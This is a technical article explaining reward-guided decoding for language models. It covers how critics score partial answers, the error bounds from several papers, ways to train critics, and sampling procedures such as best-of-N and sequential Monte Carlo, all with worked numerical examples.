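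In a dialogue task with Llama 2 7B, prefix training made no measurable difference. The average reward was −0.97 for both methods with greedy decoding and −0.88 for the new method with sampling. Best-of-N with ten replies worked better than guiding with prefixes, though it used far more computation. GPT-4 preferred the best-of-N reply in 53% of comparisons and the prefix-trained method's reply in 36%.

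The theorem does not cover every reward model used for decoding. Rashid and colleagues include RAD in their criticism, but they also say it uses a loss at every token, which prevents its prefix scores from being arbitrary.

Training on prefixes of preferred replies also does not estimate the value of a prefix, which depends on how the base model would continue it. Even with unlimited data, the resulting scores reflect how often such a prefix led to the preferred reply in the dataset. If skilled writers produced the dataset, a difficult but promising opening may score highly even though the base model nearly always continues it badly.

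The prefix test in the table measures the right quantity because the base model writes the continuations. The estimated pass rate has a standard error of up to 0.11 with 20 continuations per prefix and up to 0.05 with 100. A builder should compare scores with pass rates over many prefixes, because a disagreement on a single prefix may be sampling error.

### How often the base model succeeds

If each output passes with probability p, filtering with a 0/1 reward takes an average of N = 1/p draws to get the first pass. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

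The number of draws needed to get a pass varies widely around this average. At p = 0.01, 100 draws contain no passing output 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one pass takes 299 draws, which is why the table lists 300. If none of the 300 passes, the pass rate for that prompt is probably below 1%, though not necessarily zero.

The builder should check the pass rate on each prompt, because an average of 20% could mean that the model always solves a fifth of the prompts and never solves the rest. Guidance would then have nothing to improve on the solved prompts and no successes to select on the others. Switching to the exponential target would not help with the unsolved prompts, because its pass rate is zero whenever the base model's is.

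Coverage measures the same difficulty as a ratio. For a finished output, it is the output's probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model. With a 0/1 reward, this ratio is 1/p for every passing output. For a single token under the exact next-token rule, it is the value after the token divided by the value before it. In the A/B example, the ratio is 0.6/0.20 = 3 for opening with B and 5 for a complete correct answer. The remaining factor of 5/3 comes from the later tokens, which raise the value from 0.6 to 1.

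Small ratios multiply over many steps. For example, a task might have 20 steps, each with two options that the base model is equally likely to choose, only one of which is right. Each right choice doubles the value, so a completely correct output has a ratio of 2^20 = 1,048,576. Filtering would need about a million complete drafts to find a correct one.

With a critic that is always right, the sampler can instead redraw each wrong option as soon as it appears. This takes two draws per step on average, or 40 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues attribute a critic's potential advantage, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps, to this gap between the computation needed per step and the computation needed per output.

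### How small errors in a critic add up

Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which a critic with modest errors guides a sampler badly. The first extends the toy problem with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where an output passes if it contains no *c*. The target gives *a* and *b* equal probability at each step. Suppose the critic is exact except that it scores prefixes 10% too high when they end in *a*. The sampler then chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5.

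Over 400 tokens, the critic's error raises the expected number of a's from 200 to 209.5, which is about one standard deviation (10). The shift grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. At 1,600 tokens, the same critic therefore shifts the count by 1.9 standard deviations.

Total variation distance, a common measure of such sampling errors, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.37 for the 400-token example. All the outputs still pass, because the critic correctly scores anything containing a c as 0. The errors harm the variety of the outputs, which someone who needed only one passing string would not notice.

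In the other example, the critic is one step late. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and an exponential target favours ones so that each digit should be 1 with probability 0.73. The critic gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last digit. Every score is within a factor of two of the true value, but the two possible next digits always get the same score, so the sampler chooses each half the time. After 100 digits, the output contains 50 ones on average instead of 73, the same as without guidance.

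A critic that responds late is still useful, because its next score reflects the digit the sampler has just chosen. Using that score requires a method that can discard or revise a draft, rather than only add tokens to it. Such delays seem likely in code, where a mistake in one line may become recognisable only when a later line uses the result.

### How accurate the critic has to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a critic by its Bellman error. The true value of a prefix equals the average of the values one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, but a learned critic's scores usually don't satisfy this equality. The Bellman error is at most ε if, for every prefix, the critic's score and the same weighted average of its scores one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

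In the A/B example, suppose the critic gives 0.20 before the first token, 0.1 after A and 0.3 after B. Weighted by the probabilities of A and B, the average one step later is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. The critic's value before the token differs from this average by a factor of 0.20/0.14 = 1.43, so the Bellman error at this prefix is 0.43. This calculation needs no true values, so a builder can run it on a critic without labelled data.

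A critic can have a small Bellman error and still be wrong, because its scores may be consistent with one another but fit a different reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the scores are the exact values for another reward, the sampler's error depends on how far that reward differs from the intended one and does not grow with the length of the output.

Zhu and Lu require the Bellman error ε to be O(1/T), meaning at most a constant divided by the number of steps T. Errors at successive steps can multiply, so a score may be wrong by a factor of up to (1 + ε)^T. If ε is 1/T, this factor stays below 2.72 however long the output is. If ε stays at 0.1, the factor can reach 2.6 after 10 steps and almost 14,000 after 100.

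They prove that SMC needs at most

N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles to bring the total variation distance down to δ. Here L is the largest factor by which the critic's score can rise or fall in one step. When ε is O(1/T), the term with the large exponent stays below a constant, and the number of particles grows only in proportion to T. Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound. In the worst case, a sampler that can only draw from the base model and call the critic needs time proportional to at least (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so a fixed Bellman error eventually makes some tasks intractable for any such method.

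The particle formula does not apply directly to a 0/1 reward, because a score of 0 makes L infinite. The exponential target avoids zeros, but the formula can still give very large numbers. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.5, L can be as large as 7.39, which makes L⁶ about 163,000.

A critic that misses the O(1/T) condition may still be useful. For a single draft guided at every step, Zhu and Lu bound the total variation distance by 2Tε. In the example with a, b and c, the Bellman error is about 0.05 at nearly every step, so the bound over 400 steps is 40, although the distance cannot exceed 1 and is actually 0.37. The errors here mostly cancel instead of multiplying, and the Bellman condition does not account for this cancellation.

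Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, use a condition that does. They compare the critic's scores with the true values directly and average over the prefixes that matter for the target. For SMC with H steps and N particles, they prove that the total variation distance is at most

√(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N)

C_act is the largest coverage ratio of any single step. C_χ² is an upper limit on the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution of prefixes under the target and the distribution implied by the critic's scores. This divergence equals the average ratio of true to implied probability over prefixes drawn from the target, minus 1. A perfect critic has a divergence of 0. A divergence of 1 already allows large errors, such as the critic scoring half of the target's prefixes 2.4 times too high and the other half 2.4 times too low.

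With ten steps, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 10² × 2 × 2 / 0.1² = 40,000 particles. Even with a perfect critic, the formula gives 20,000. Few builders could run that many, but filtering with a 0/1 reward needs far fewer drafts in this case. If no step has a ratio above 2, no ten-step output has a ratio above 2^10 = 1,024, so filtering produces an exact sample after at most 1,024 drafts on average. With the same constants, the SMC bound is smaller than 2^H only from 17 steps onwards.

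The bound is more useful for seeing how the number of particles grows, which is with the square of the number of steps rather than exponentially. It can also help in choosing what counts as a step. For example, if 20 tokens each have a coverage ratio of 2 and each token is a step, H² · C_act is 400 × 2 = 800. Grouping the tokens in pairs gives 10 steps with ratios of up to 4, so the product is up to 100 × 4 = 400. Treating all 20 tokens as a single step gives about a million. If the critic is equally accurate in each case, very short and very long steps both waste particles.

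### Testing the bounds in practice

These predictions are usually impossible to check on a language model because nobody knows the true values. Golowich and colleagues get around this with a task they call prompt switching. The base distribution is the responses of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to one prompt, such as a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace. The target is the same model's responses to another prompt, such as the same request with an instruction to tell the story as a news article.

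The reward is the probability of a text under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The same ratio for a prefix is exactly that prefix's value. The experimenters can therefore use a perfect critic or distort it by a controlled amount, and they can compare the results with samples from the true target.

One experiment used a perfect critic and varied the target prompt across 50 cases, running SMC with 32 particles on texts of 32 tokens. The sampling error was larger when the target's token probabilities were further from the base model's. Another experiment used the same prompt for the base model and the target, so the base model needed no steering, but the critic favoured one of 50 writing styles, a bias that faded to zero by the last of 64 tokens. The sampling error rose with the critic's error. Both results agree with the theory, as does a further test in which the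 error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128.

However, the experiments support the direction of these effects more than they support the formula. Golowich and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergences to measure coverage and, in the distorted-critic experiment, critic error, because the largest coverage ratio was practically impossible to compute and estimates of the chi-squared divergence were too unstable. They also report that the chi-squared divergences were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these runs, although SMC still used the critic effectively. The texts were also short, and all came from one small model.

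The prediction about critic error failed on mathematics. Golowich and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, to guide a small Qwen2.5 model on ten problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They varied the critic's temperature, a setting that, when low, gives a slightly better draft a much higher score. For each temperature, they estimated the chi-squared divergence and measured how often a randomly chosen final draft was correct. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy.

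Golowich and colleagues suspect that a low temperature removes wrong drafts more effectively but also makes the sampler miss some kinds of correct solution. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only ten problems, one base model and one critic, so it still needs testing in other settings.

### Sampling faithfully and finding one right answer

The A/B example shows that accuracy and divergence can rise together. When exact values guide only the first token, the output opens with A 40% of the time and the pass rate is 0.40. Raising the two values, 0.1 and 0.6, to the third power sharpens the critic and gives 0.001 and 0.216. The output then opens with A 2% of the time, and the pass rate rises to 0.59.

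The sharpened version matches the target distribution much less closely. The chi-squared divergence for the first token rises from 0 to about 8, because correct answers that open with A have almost disappeared. This does not matter to someone who wants only one correct answer, since one that opens with B is just as good.

With a 0/1 reward and a perfect critic, always choosing the token with the highest value leads to a correct answer whenever the starting value is above 0. The value of a prefix is an average of the values one token later, so at least one next token has a value at least as high as the current one. The value therefore never falls along this path, and since a finished output has a value of either 0 or 1, the path must end at 1. However, on a given prompt this procedure finds the same answer every time unless there are ties.

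For graded rewards, the same greedy procedure can fail badly. In an example adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 20 digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An output earns 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0, 1/512 if it starts with 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward after an opening 0 is 1/1,024, the chance that the last ten digits are all 0. After an opening 1 it is 1/512, so the greedy procedure chooses 1 and earns 1/512. A sampler that weights outputs by their reward opens with 0 a third of the time and then earns the full reward. Random sampling may therefore be better even for a builder who cares only about the highest reward.

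Faithful sampling matters most when outputs must vary, as with software test cases or candidate molecules, and when the base model's preferences carry information that the reward leaves out. For example, a test suite gives a readable program and an obscure one the same score if both are correct. A sampler that keeps the base model's proportions among passing programs also keeps the base model's stylistic tendencies.

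These aims require different measurements of the critic. To find one right answer, the critic mainly has to rank promising prefixes above hopeless ones, and a builder can check this ranking on prefixes that the base model has already finished many times. Sharpening the scores helps only if the ranking is right. If the critic in the A/B example scored A above B, sharpening would send nearly all drafts to A, the worse opening. For faithful sampling, the ratios between the scores must also be right, so the builder should compare them with the ratios between measured pass rates.

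## Getting a critic that can score unfinished answers

A decoding system can estimate a prefix's value with a critic trained in advance or by generating continuations of the prefix during decoding. Methods for training a critic differ in what they treat as the correct score for a prefix, which determines what the critic estimates and where it makes errors.

### Regression on finished answers

In the simplest method, the base model writes complete answers to a set of prompts, and every prefix of an answer gets the answer's reward as its label. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, fit the critic by minimising

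loss = ½ · Σ (V(prefix) − r)²

where the sum runs over the prefixes of an answer and r is the answer's reward. Each label reflects only one of the many ways the prefix could have continued. However, the squared error is lowest when the critic returns the average label of all answers that share the prefix. If the base model wrote those answers, this average approaches the expected reward. Yang and Klein train a binary classifier for 0/1 rewards, which has the same optimum.

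With a 0/1 reward, the critic therefore estimates the probability P that the base model will finish correctly. The value for the exponential target is then 1 + P · (exp(1/β) − 1), so one critic works for every β. With graded rewards, the critic has to be trained on labels of exp(r/β), so each β needs its own critic, and at small β a few very large labels dominate the loss.

Noise is the usual reason regression fails. A 500-token answer supplies 500 training pairs, but they all share one outcome. If 1% of answers pass, 10,000 answers contain only about 100 successes. In an extreme case, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, and essentially none contained a correct couplet. They therefore trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, because each property is much more common than all three together. Adding the classifiers' log-probabilities gives the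 right combined score if the three properties are independent given the prefix.

When the reward does not split this way, a builder can oversample passing answers when training the critic and correct its scores afterwards. Oversampling them tenfold multiplies the critic's odds by ten, so a prefix with a true P of 0.1 would score 0.53 without the correction.

### Learning from the score one token later

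Temporal-difference learning replaces the final outcome with the critic's own scores one token later. In the version that Mudgal and colleagues call CD-Q, the training target for an unfinished prefix is

Σ p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token)

summed over the vocabulary. At the end token, the target is the reward. In the A/B example, regression gives the empty prefix labels of 0 and 1, which average 0.20 only over many answers. The CD-Q target is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 immediately, provided that the scores after A and B are already right.

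Early in training, only the end token has a reliable target, and accurate scores have to spread backwards from there. An error in a late score becomes part of the target for every earlier prefix, which is the typical failure of this method.

CriticControl's loss covers the range between the two approaches. It uses the temporal-difference error

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(prefix at t+1) − V(prefix at t)

where r_t is zero until the text ends and γ is a discount factor. For each prefix, Kim and colleagues add up the errors from that point on, multiplying the error i steps ahead by (γλ)^i, and square the sum. With λ = 0, only the next step counts. With γ = λ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel and leave r − V(prefix), which is ordinary regression.

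Kim and colleagues also generated their topic-control training texts at a temperature of 2 to give the critic more variety. Sampling at this temperature means taking the square root of every token probability and rescaling the results. In the A/B example, the opening probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, so the value of the empty prefix rises from 0.20 to 0.27 even if the probabilities of later tokens stay the same. The critic then predicts the success of a more random model than the one it will steer. CD-Q avoids this problem because its target weights each token by the base model's own probability, so the training text can come from another source.

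Mudgal and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic with response length as the reward and found the regression critic's predictions much noisier. On human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, the two critics did equally well. Each picked the preferred reply in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their labels. The benefit of one-step targets therefore seems to depend on the reward. Zhu and Lu also give a theoretical reason to prefer these targets, which is that they control the one-step error that their theory limits.

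### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train a critic by comparing prefixes of good outputs with prefixes that the critic itself currently favours. Multiplying the base model's probability of each prefix by the critic's score, and rescaling, gives an implied distribution over prefixes of a given length. The loss is the sum, over all lengths, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's distribution of prefixes to this implied one. Its gradient gives the update direction

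(average of ∇ log V over target prefixes) − (average of ∇ log V over implied prefixes)

Each update raises the scores of prefixes that are more common under the target distribution than under the one the critic implies, and lowers the scores of those that are less common. A critic that scores prefixes A and B equally implies the base model's split of 80 to 20, but passing answers split 40 to 60. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises B's until the splits match, which happens when B scores six times as high as A.

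The method determines only these ratios, because doubling every score at one length leaves the implied distribution unchanged. A builder can therefore use the scores to compare drafts of the same length for the same prompt, but not as probabilities of success.

When training a critic fails, the cause is usually a lack of good examples. Filtering the base model's outputs provides these examples if enough outputs pass. If too few pass, Zhao and colleagues use the current critic to guide sampling, then weight the finished outputs by the true reward. This doesn't help if none of the outputs receives any reward.

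A related method, SIXO, trains a classifier to predict whether a prefix came from the target distribution or the base model. With equal numbers of each in training, the classifier's odds that a prefix came from the target converge to target(prefix)/p(prefix), which equals V(prefix)/Z. In the example, these odds are 0.5 for A and 3 for B.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the four ways of training a critic led to these divergences from the target:

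| Critic training | Toxic stories | One-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 0.73 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Classification, as in FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 |

Contrastive learning came closest in both tasks, although SIXO did better on infilling. The models were small, and in these two tasks a classifier supplied a smooth reward. A long solution scored only 0 or 1 gives a much weaker training signal, so the ranking may not hold for mathematics or code.

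### Valid steps and likely success

Process reward models score a solution after each step and are typically trained with binary cross-entropy on step labels. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes labels from people, from continuations and from language models acting as judges. Qwen-PRM combines human and automated labels and filters them by consensus. Shepherd-PRM uses only automated labels and detects errors less precisely.

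A person checking a step usually judges whether it is valid, while continuations measure how often a particular model reaches the right answer from that step. The two can disagree in either direction. In simplifying 16/64, crossing out the two sixes gives 1/4. The step is invalid, but the answer is right, so the draft will almost certainly pass. If a problem instead asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a draft that starts listing them (1, 3, 7, 9) contains no mistake, but a small model will probably lose count long before it has listed all 400.

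The exact next-token rule requires the probability that the finished answer will succeed. A critic trained only on whether the steps are valid would keep a valid list of steps that has no hope of reaching the answer, and discard a draft whose errors happen to cancel out. However, if the checker compares only final answers, a critic trained on success also gives high scores to bad reasoning that happens to end well, which matters to anyone who reads the solution. Validity also doesn't depend on which model finishes the answer, so a validity critic should be easier to reuse with other models.

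How developers convert continuations into labels also affects what the critic learns. If they label a step 1 whenever at least one of eight continuations passes, the critic learns to predict 1 − (1 − V)^8, where V is the probability that a single continuation passes. For a prefix with V = 0.1, this is 0.57.

Labelling also affects how to combine step scores into one score for the prefix. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, list three options, which are the product, the minimum and the last score. They cite earlier work finding that the best choice depends on how developers labelled the data. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole prefix is valid. If each score is the probability of final success, the last one is enough.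 Multiplying ten such scores of 0.8 would give 0.11 for a prefix that succeeds 80% of the time. Puri and colleagues also give the scoring model all the steps as a single block and read only the final score, which worked surprisingly well in their tests.

### Lookahead without training

Lookahead estimates a prefix's value directly. The base model continues the prefix J times, the checker scores the finished outputs, and the estimate is the average

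V̂(prefix) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_J) / J

The estimate is right on average and needs no training data. For a 0/1 reward, its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/J), and all J continuations fail with probability (1 − V)^J. The table below shows the noise for a prefix with a true value of 0.3. The last column gives the chance that this prefix scores strictly higher than one with a true value of 0.1.

| Continuations (J) | Standard error | Chance of a zero score | Chance of outscoring the worse prefix |
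|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 24% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 6% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 89% |

Repeated checks make at least one zero more likely. If a draft's value stays at 0.3 and the system checks it after each of nine successive steps with J = 8, the chance of at least one zero is 41%.

Lookahead also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a 500-token answer is generated in ten equal steps, and the system runs eight continuations to the end of the answer after each of the first nine. The continuations add up to 18,000 tokens, so with its own 500, one guided draft uses as many tokens as 37 complete answers.

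Lookahead is also less useful with an exact 0/1 checker, because any score above zero means that at least one continuation has already passed, and someone who needs only one correct answer can stop there. It is more useful for graded rewards, for drawing varied outputs in the right proportions, and for labelling the training data of a critic that will later work without lookahead.

### Smoothing the estimate

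A score of zero is risky in sequential Monte Carlo because a draft with zero weight gets no copies and disappears for good. Smoothing adds a few imaginary continuations to the real ones. If s of the J continuations pass, the smoothed score is

(s + m · p₀) / (J + m)

where p₀ is a prior guess, such as the base model's pass rate on the prompt, and m is the number of imaginary continuations. With p₀ = 0.2 and m = 2, eight failures give 0.04 instead of 0, and two failures give 0.10. The smaller sample moves the score less far from the prior, as it should. A trained critic can also supply p₀, in which case the continuations correct its estimate.

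With too much smoothing, the system keeps copying hopeless drafts. If 31 of 32 drafts score 0.04 and one scores 0.6, the good draft receives only about a third of the copies. If the system later weights finished outputs by the exact reward and divides out the earlier scores, smoothing affects how efficiently the sampler approaches the target distribution but not the distribution itself. If a parser or another exact check has ruled out a draft, its score should stay at zero.

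Puri and colleagues resample in proportion to the exponential of the score, which has a similar effect. If scores run from 0 to 1, a draft scoring 0 still gets 37% of the weight of a draft scoring 1. This protects unlucky drafts but also shrinks real differences, since a draft scoring 0.6 gets only 1.65 times the weight of one scoring 0.1, instead of 6 times.

### Scoring every candidate token in one call

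A critic that gives one score per prefix must run once for each candidate next token. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with FaRMA, a reward model that has the same kind of output layer as a language model. Given the text so far, it scores every possible next token at once.

They tested FaRMA on summaries of Reddit posts, with Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and a critic of the same size. The older methods took an average of 19.4 seconds per summary, and FaRMA took 2.99. The table gives the average number of model calls per summary and the total time for 100 summaries. A separate reward model provided the final scores, which have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19.

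| Method | Base model calls | Critic calls | Minutes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| ARGS with prefix training | 58 | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |

CARDS makes fewer critic calls because it doesn't score every token, but it calls the base model far more often. FaRMA's lead over CARDS in reward is only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, so its gain in speed is much better established than its gain in quality. Controlled Decoding's ten critic calls per token may also be due to this implementation, since Mudgal and colleagues describe their token-by-token version as needing only one.

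FaRMA also differs from the other methods in its training target. It alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on complete replies and a loss that pulls a prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. In theory, each prefix then gets the reward of its best possible completion instead of the average reward of the base model's completions.

Rashid and colleagues defend this choice with an example. After one prefix, the base model's reply gets a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and after another it always gets 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a critic trained on averages scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best reply. The exponential target already addresses much of this objection, since at β = 1, exponentiating before averaging gives about 202 for the first prefix and 55 for the second.

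Scoring a prefix by its best possible completion also works poorly for verifiable rewards. With a 0/1 reward, any prefix that the model could still complete correctly scores 1, even one with a serious mistake, because the model could in principle notice the mistake and start again. A critic trained on these scores would rate nearly all drafts alike. For code and mathematics, it makes more sense to keep FaRMA's output layer and train it to predict the chance of success.

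### How well current process reward models predict success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM by having several base models finish each prefix many times. On MATH500 and the harder AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, the scores tended to overestimate the chance of a correct answer. In some cases, a distinct group of prefixes scored near 1 even though the base model almost never completed them correctly. The overestimation was worse for weaker base models and harder problems. This is unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on the model that finishes the answer, and a process reward model has no information about which model that is.

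Overestimation can distort the weights of drafts even when their ranking is right. If a critic in the A/B example gave 0.5 after A and 0.8 after B, instead of 0.1 and 0.6, the sampler would open with A 71% of the time instead of 40%.

It also matters when the score determines how many answers to draw. With a success probability of p per draw, reaching a probability C of at least one success takes

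N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. For C = 0.95 and p = 0.3, N is 9. A critic that reports 0.7 would stop after 3, which succeed only 66% of the time.

Park and colleagues correct the scores by replacing the critic's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A system can then use a cautious estimate when planning. They found that temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all scores with a single parameter, was inadequate.

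Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, note that separately predicted quantiles can cross, putting the 90th percentile below the 50th. Their method learns a quantile curve that can only rise, and it further improved calibration for critics that already ranked prefixes reliably. Using the corrected scores to decide how many answers to draw generally but not always improved accuracy over the uncorrected critic. The two studies share an author and use the same sets of competition problems, so the evidence is narrow. Critics that score individual steps of code are much scarcer.

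### Checking a critic before using it

The first check uses finished outputs, where the true reward is available. If a critic's scores at the last token don't separate passing answers from failing ones, there is little reason to trust its scores for earlier prefixes.

The prefix test described earlier can then show how calibration varies with position. One workable design is to take one answer to each of 200 problems, cut it at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and run 20 continuations from each cut, or 12,000 in all. At each position, the builder groups the prefixes by critic score and compares the scores with the pass rates. A single figure for all positions could hide that a critic is accurate near the end but uninformative at the start, where guidance can save the most work.

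Two common summary measures need careful interpretation. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the critic's score and the outcome, and even a perfect critic does not bring it to zero. When the true value is 0.3, a perfect critic's expected Brier score is 0.21 against single outcomes and about 0.01 against averages of 20 outcomes. The expected calibration error averages the gap between score and pass rate over the groups. As Park and colleagues note, a critic can bring it to zero by giving every prefix the overall pass rate.

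A critic may look accurate overall because it separates easy problems from hard ones, but a sampler has to choose between partial answers to the same problem. The builder should therefore also test how well the critic ranks partial answers within a single problem.

A new base model requires new continuations, preferably from prefixes it wrote itself. Mudgal and colleagues moved a critic to larger models in the same PaLM 2 family without retraining, and it still performed about as well as best-of-N. But the rewards were length and helpfulness, which probably depend less on the model's skill than success in mathematics does. If the new model changes the pass rates but not their order, recalibrating the critic on a few hundred prefixes may be enough, but a change in order requires retraining. RAD's weaker results on LLaMA suggest that the new model should also use the same tokenizer, at least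 when the critic scores individual tokens.

A critic can learn to favour long or confident answers because correct answers in its training data tended to be that way, so length and style need a separate test. When Mudgal and colleagues steered replies towards helpfulness, the replies also became longer, and the gain in helpfulness shrank when a penalty kept them at their original length. A builder can check for length bias by comparing the critic's scores for long and short prefixes with similar measured pass rates.

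A more direct test is to edit a prefix without changing its mathematics or program logic. The builder might reword a step, add a sentence such as "Let me verify this carefully", or split one step into two, and run continuations from both versions to compare their pass rates. The critic's score should change only as much as the pass rate does. Splitting steps is particularly useful for testing a critic that multiplies step scores, because replacing one step scored 0.9 with two steps scored 0.9 each lowers the overall score by 10% even though the reasoning is the same.

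## Choosing the sampling procedure

Without a usable critic, a system can still draw complete answers and score them. With a critic, it can also reweight single tokens, select blocks of text, run sequential Monte Carlo, or backtrack. These procedures differ in how much text they generate, how much can run in parallel, and how the critic's errors affect them.

### Drawing complete answers

Rejection sampling draws a complete output, accepts it with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and draws again if it is rejected. With a 0/1 reward, this is the filtering described earlier. With the exponential target at β = 0.5 in the A/B example, the sampler accepts every passing answer and accepts failing ones with probability 1/7.39 = 0.135. It accepts 31% of its draws, and 65% of the accepted answers pass, matching the target. The samples are exact for outputs of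 any length, but the builder has to know the largest possible weight, and the number of draws needed per accepted sample grows with the coverage ratio of whole outputs.

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of outputs, N, and keeps the one with the highest reward. With an exact checker and a pass rate of 0.02, the probability that 100 draws contain at least one pass is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. Raising that probability to 0.95 takes 149 draws. The draws can run in parallel, so with enough hardware best-of-N takes only as long as generating the longest answer.

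Rejection sampling stops at the first success, so it needs only 50 draws on average at this pass rate. In its simplest form, however, it makes those draws one after another. Drawing in batches of 25 is a reasonable compromise. Each batch has a 40% chance of containing a pass, so the sampler needs about 2.5 batches, or 63 draws, on average.

When an exact checker passes several sampled outputs, picking one of them at random gives a sample from the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. With graded rewards, best-of-N samples from a distribution that depends on N. As N grows, that distribution moves further from the base model, and more of the sampled outputs exploit flaws in the reward.

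Soft best-of-N instead picks one of the N outputs at random, in proportion to exp(r/β), and approaches the exponential target as N grows. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, cite an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that remains:

log(1 + Var(w) / (N · E(w)²))

Here w = exp(r/β), and the mean and variance are over the base model's outputs. In the A/B example at β = 0.5, the mean is 2.28 and the variance 6.53, so the bound is 0.12 for N = 10 and 0.01 for N = 100.

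### Guiding a single draft

Token reweighting applies the exact next-token rule with the critic's scores in place of the true values. It produces only one draft, so it generates less text than the other guided procedures. But it cannot revise a token, so the critic's errors accumulate, as in the example with the letters a, b and c. The sampler also has to start again if every candidate for the next token scores zero.

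In block selection, the critic scores more text at a time. The base model generates B continuations of L tokens each, and the sampler keeps one. Rohatgi and colleagues test block best-of-N, which keeps the continuation with the highest score, and block rejection sampling, which draws one with probability proportional to its score. If a block is as long as the whole answer, block best-of-N is ordinary best-of-N.

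The number of candidates has to be large enough for the hardest step. Suppose an answer has ten steps, the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, and the critic always identifies a right step. Without guidance, the base model would get all ten steps right about six times in a million. With eight candidates per step, at least one is right 94% of the time, so the sampler gets all ten steps right only 55% of the time. With 16 candidates per step, it gets all ten right 97% of the time and generates as much text as 16 complete answers.

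### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Golowich and colleagues describe the basic version of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), with N drafts, as a loop:

1. Extend each draft by one token or block from the base model.
2. Weight each draft by the critic's score after the extension divided by its score before.
3. Resample by drawing N drafts with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Repeat until the drafts are finished.

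In the last round, the sampler replaces the critic's score with the exact reward, if available. It then draws one finished output with probability proportional to the final weights.

Dividing by the old score prevents double counting. A draft whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a weight of 3 and tends to receive extra copies in that round. If the score is still 0.6 a round later, each copy has a weight of 1. Using the score itself as the weight would reward the earlier increase again.

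Suppose four drafts each had a score of 0.2 and now score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3, or 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the total. The effective sample size indicates how many equally weighted drafts the set is worth. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 2.4

It would be 4 if all the weights were equal and 1 if a single draft had all the weight.

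Resampling gives the best draft 2.4 copies on average, but that draft takes all four places 13% of the time and disappears 2.6% of the time. Each draft that scored 0.1 disappears 66% of the time. On average, about 2.3 of the four original drafts survive.

Systematic resampling reduces this randomness by using evenly spaced draws instead of independent ones, so the best draft always gets two or three copies. The sampler can also multiply the weights across rounds and resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often N/2. For the four drafts here, that threshold is 2, and they would continue without resampling.

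Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N on MATH500, using 32 drafts for each method and 100 runs per problem. Both methods returned the finished answer with the highest critic score. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. This per-problem result is stronger evidence for SMC than a higher average would be, because SMC could have a higher average and still do worse on many problems.

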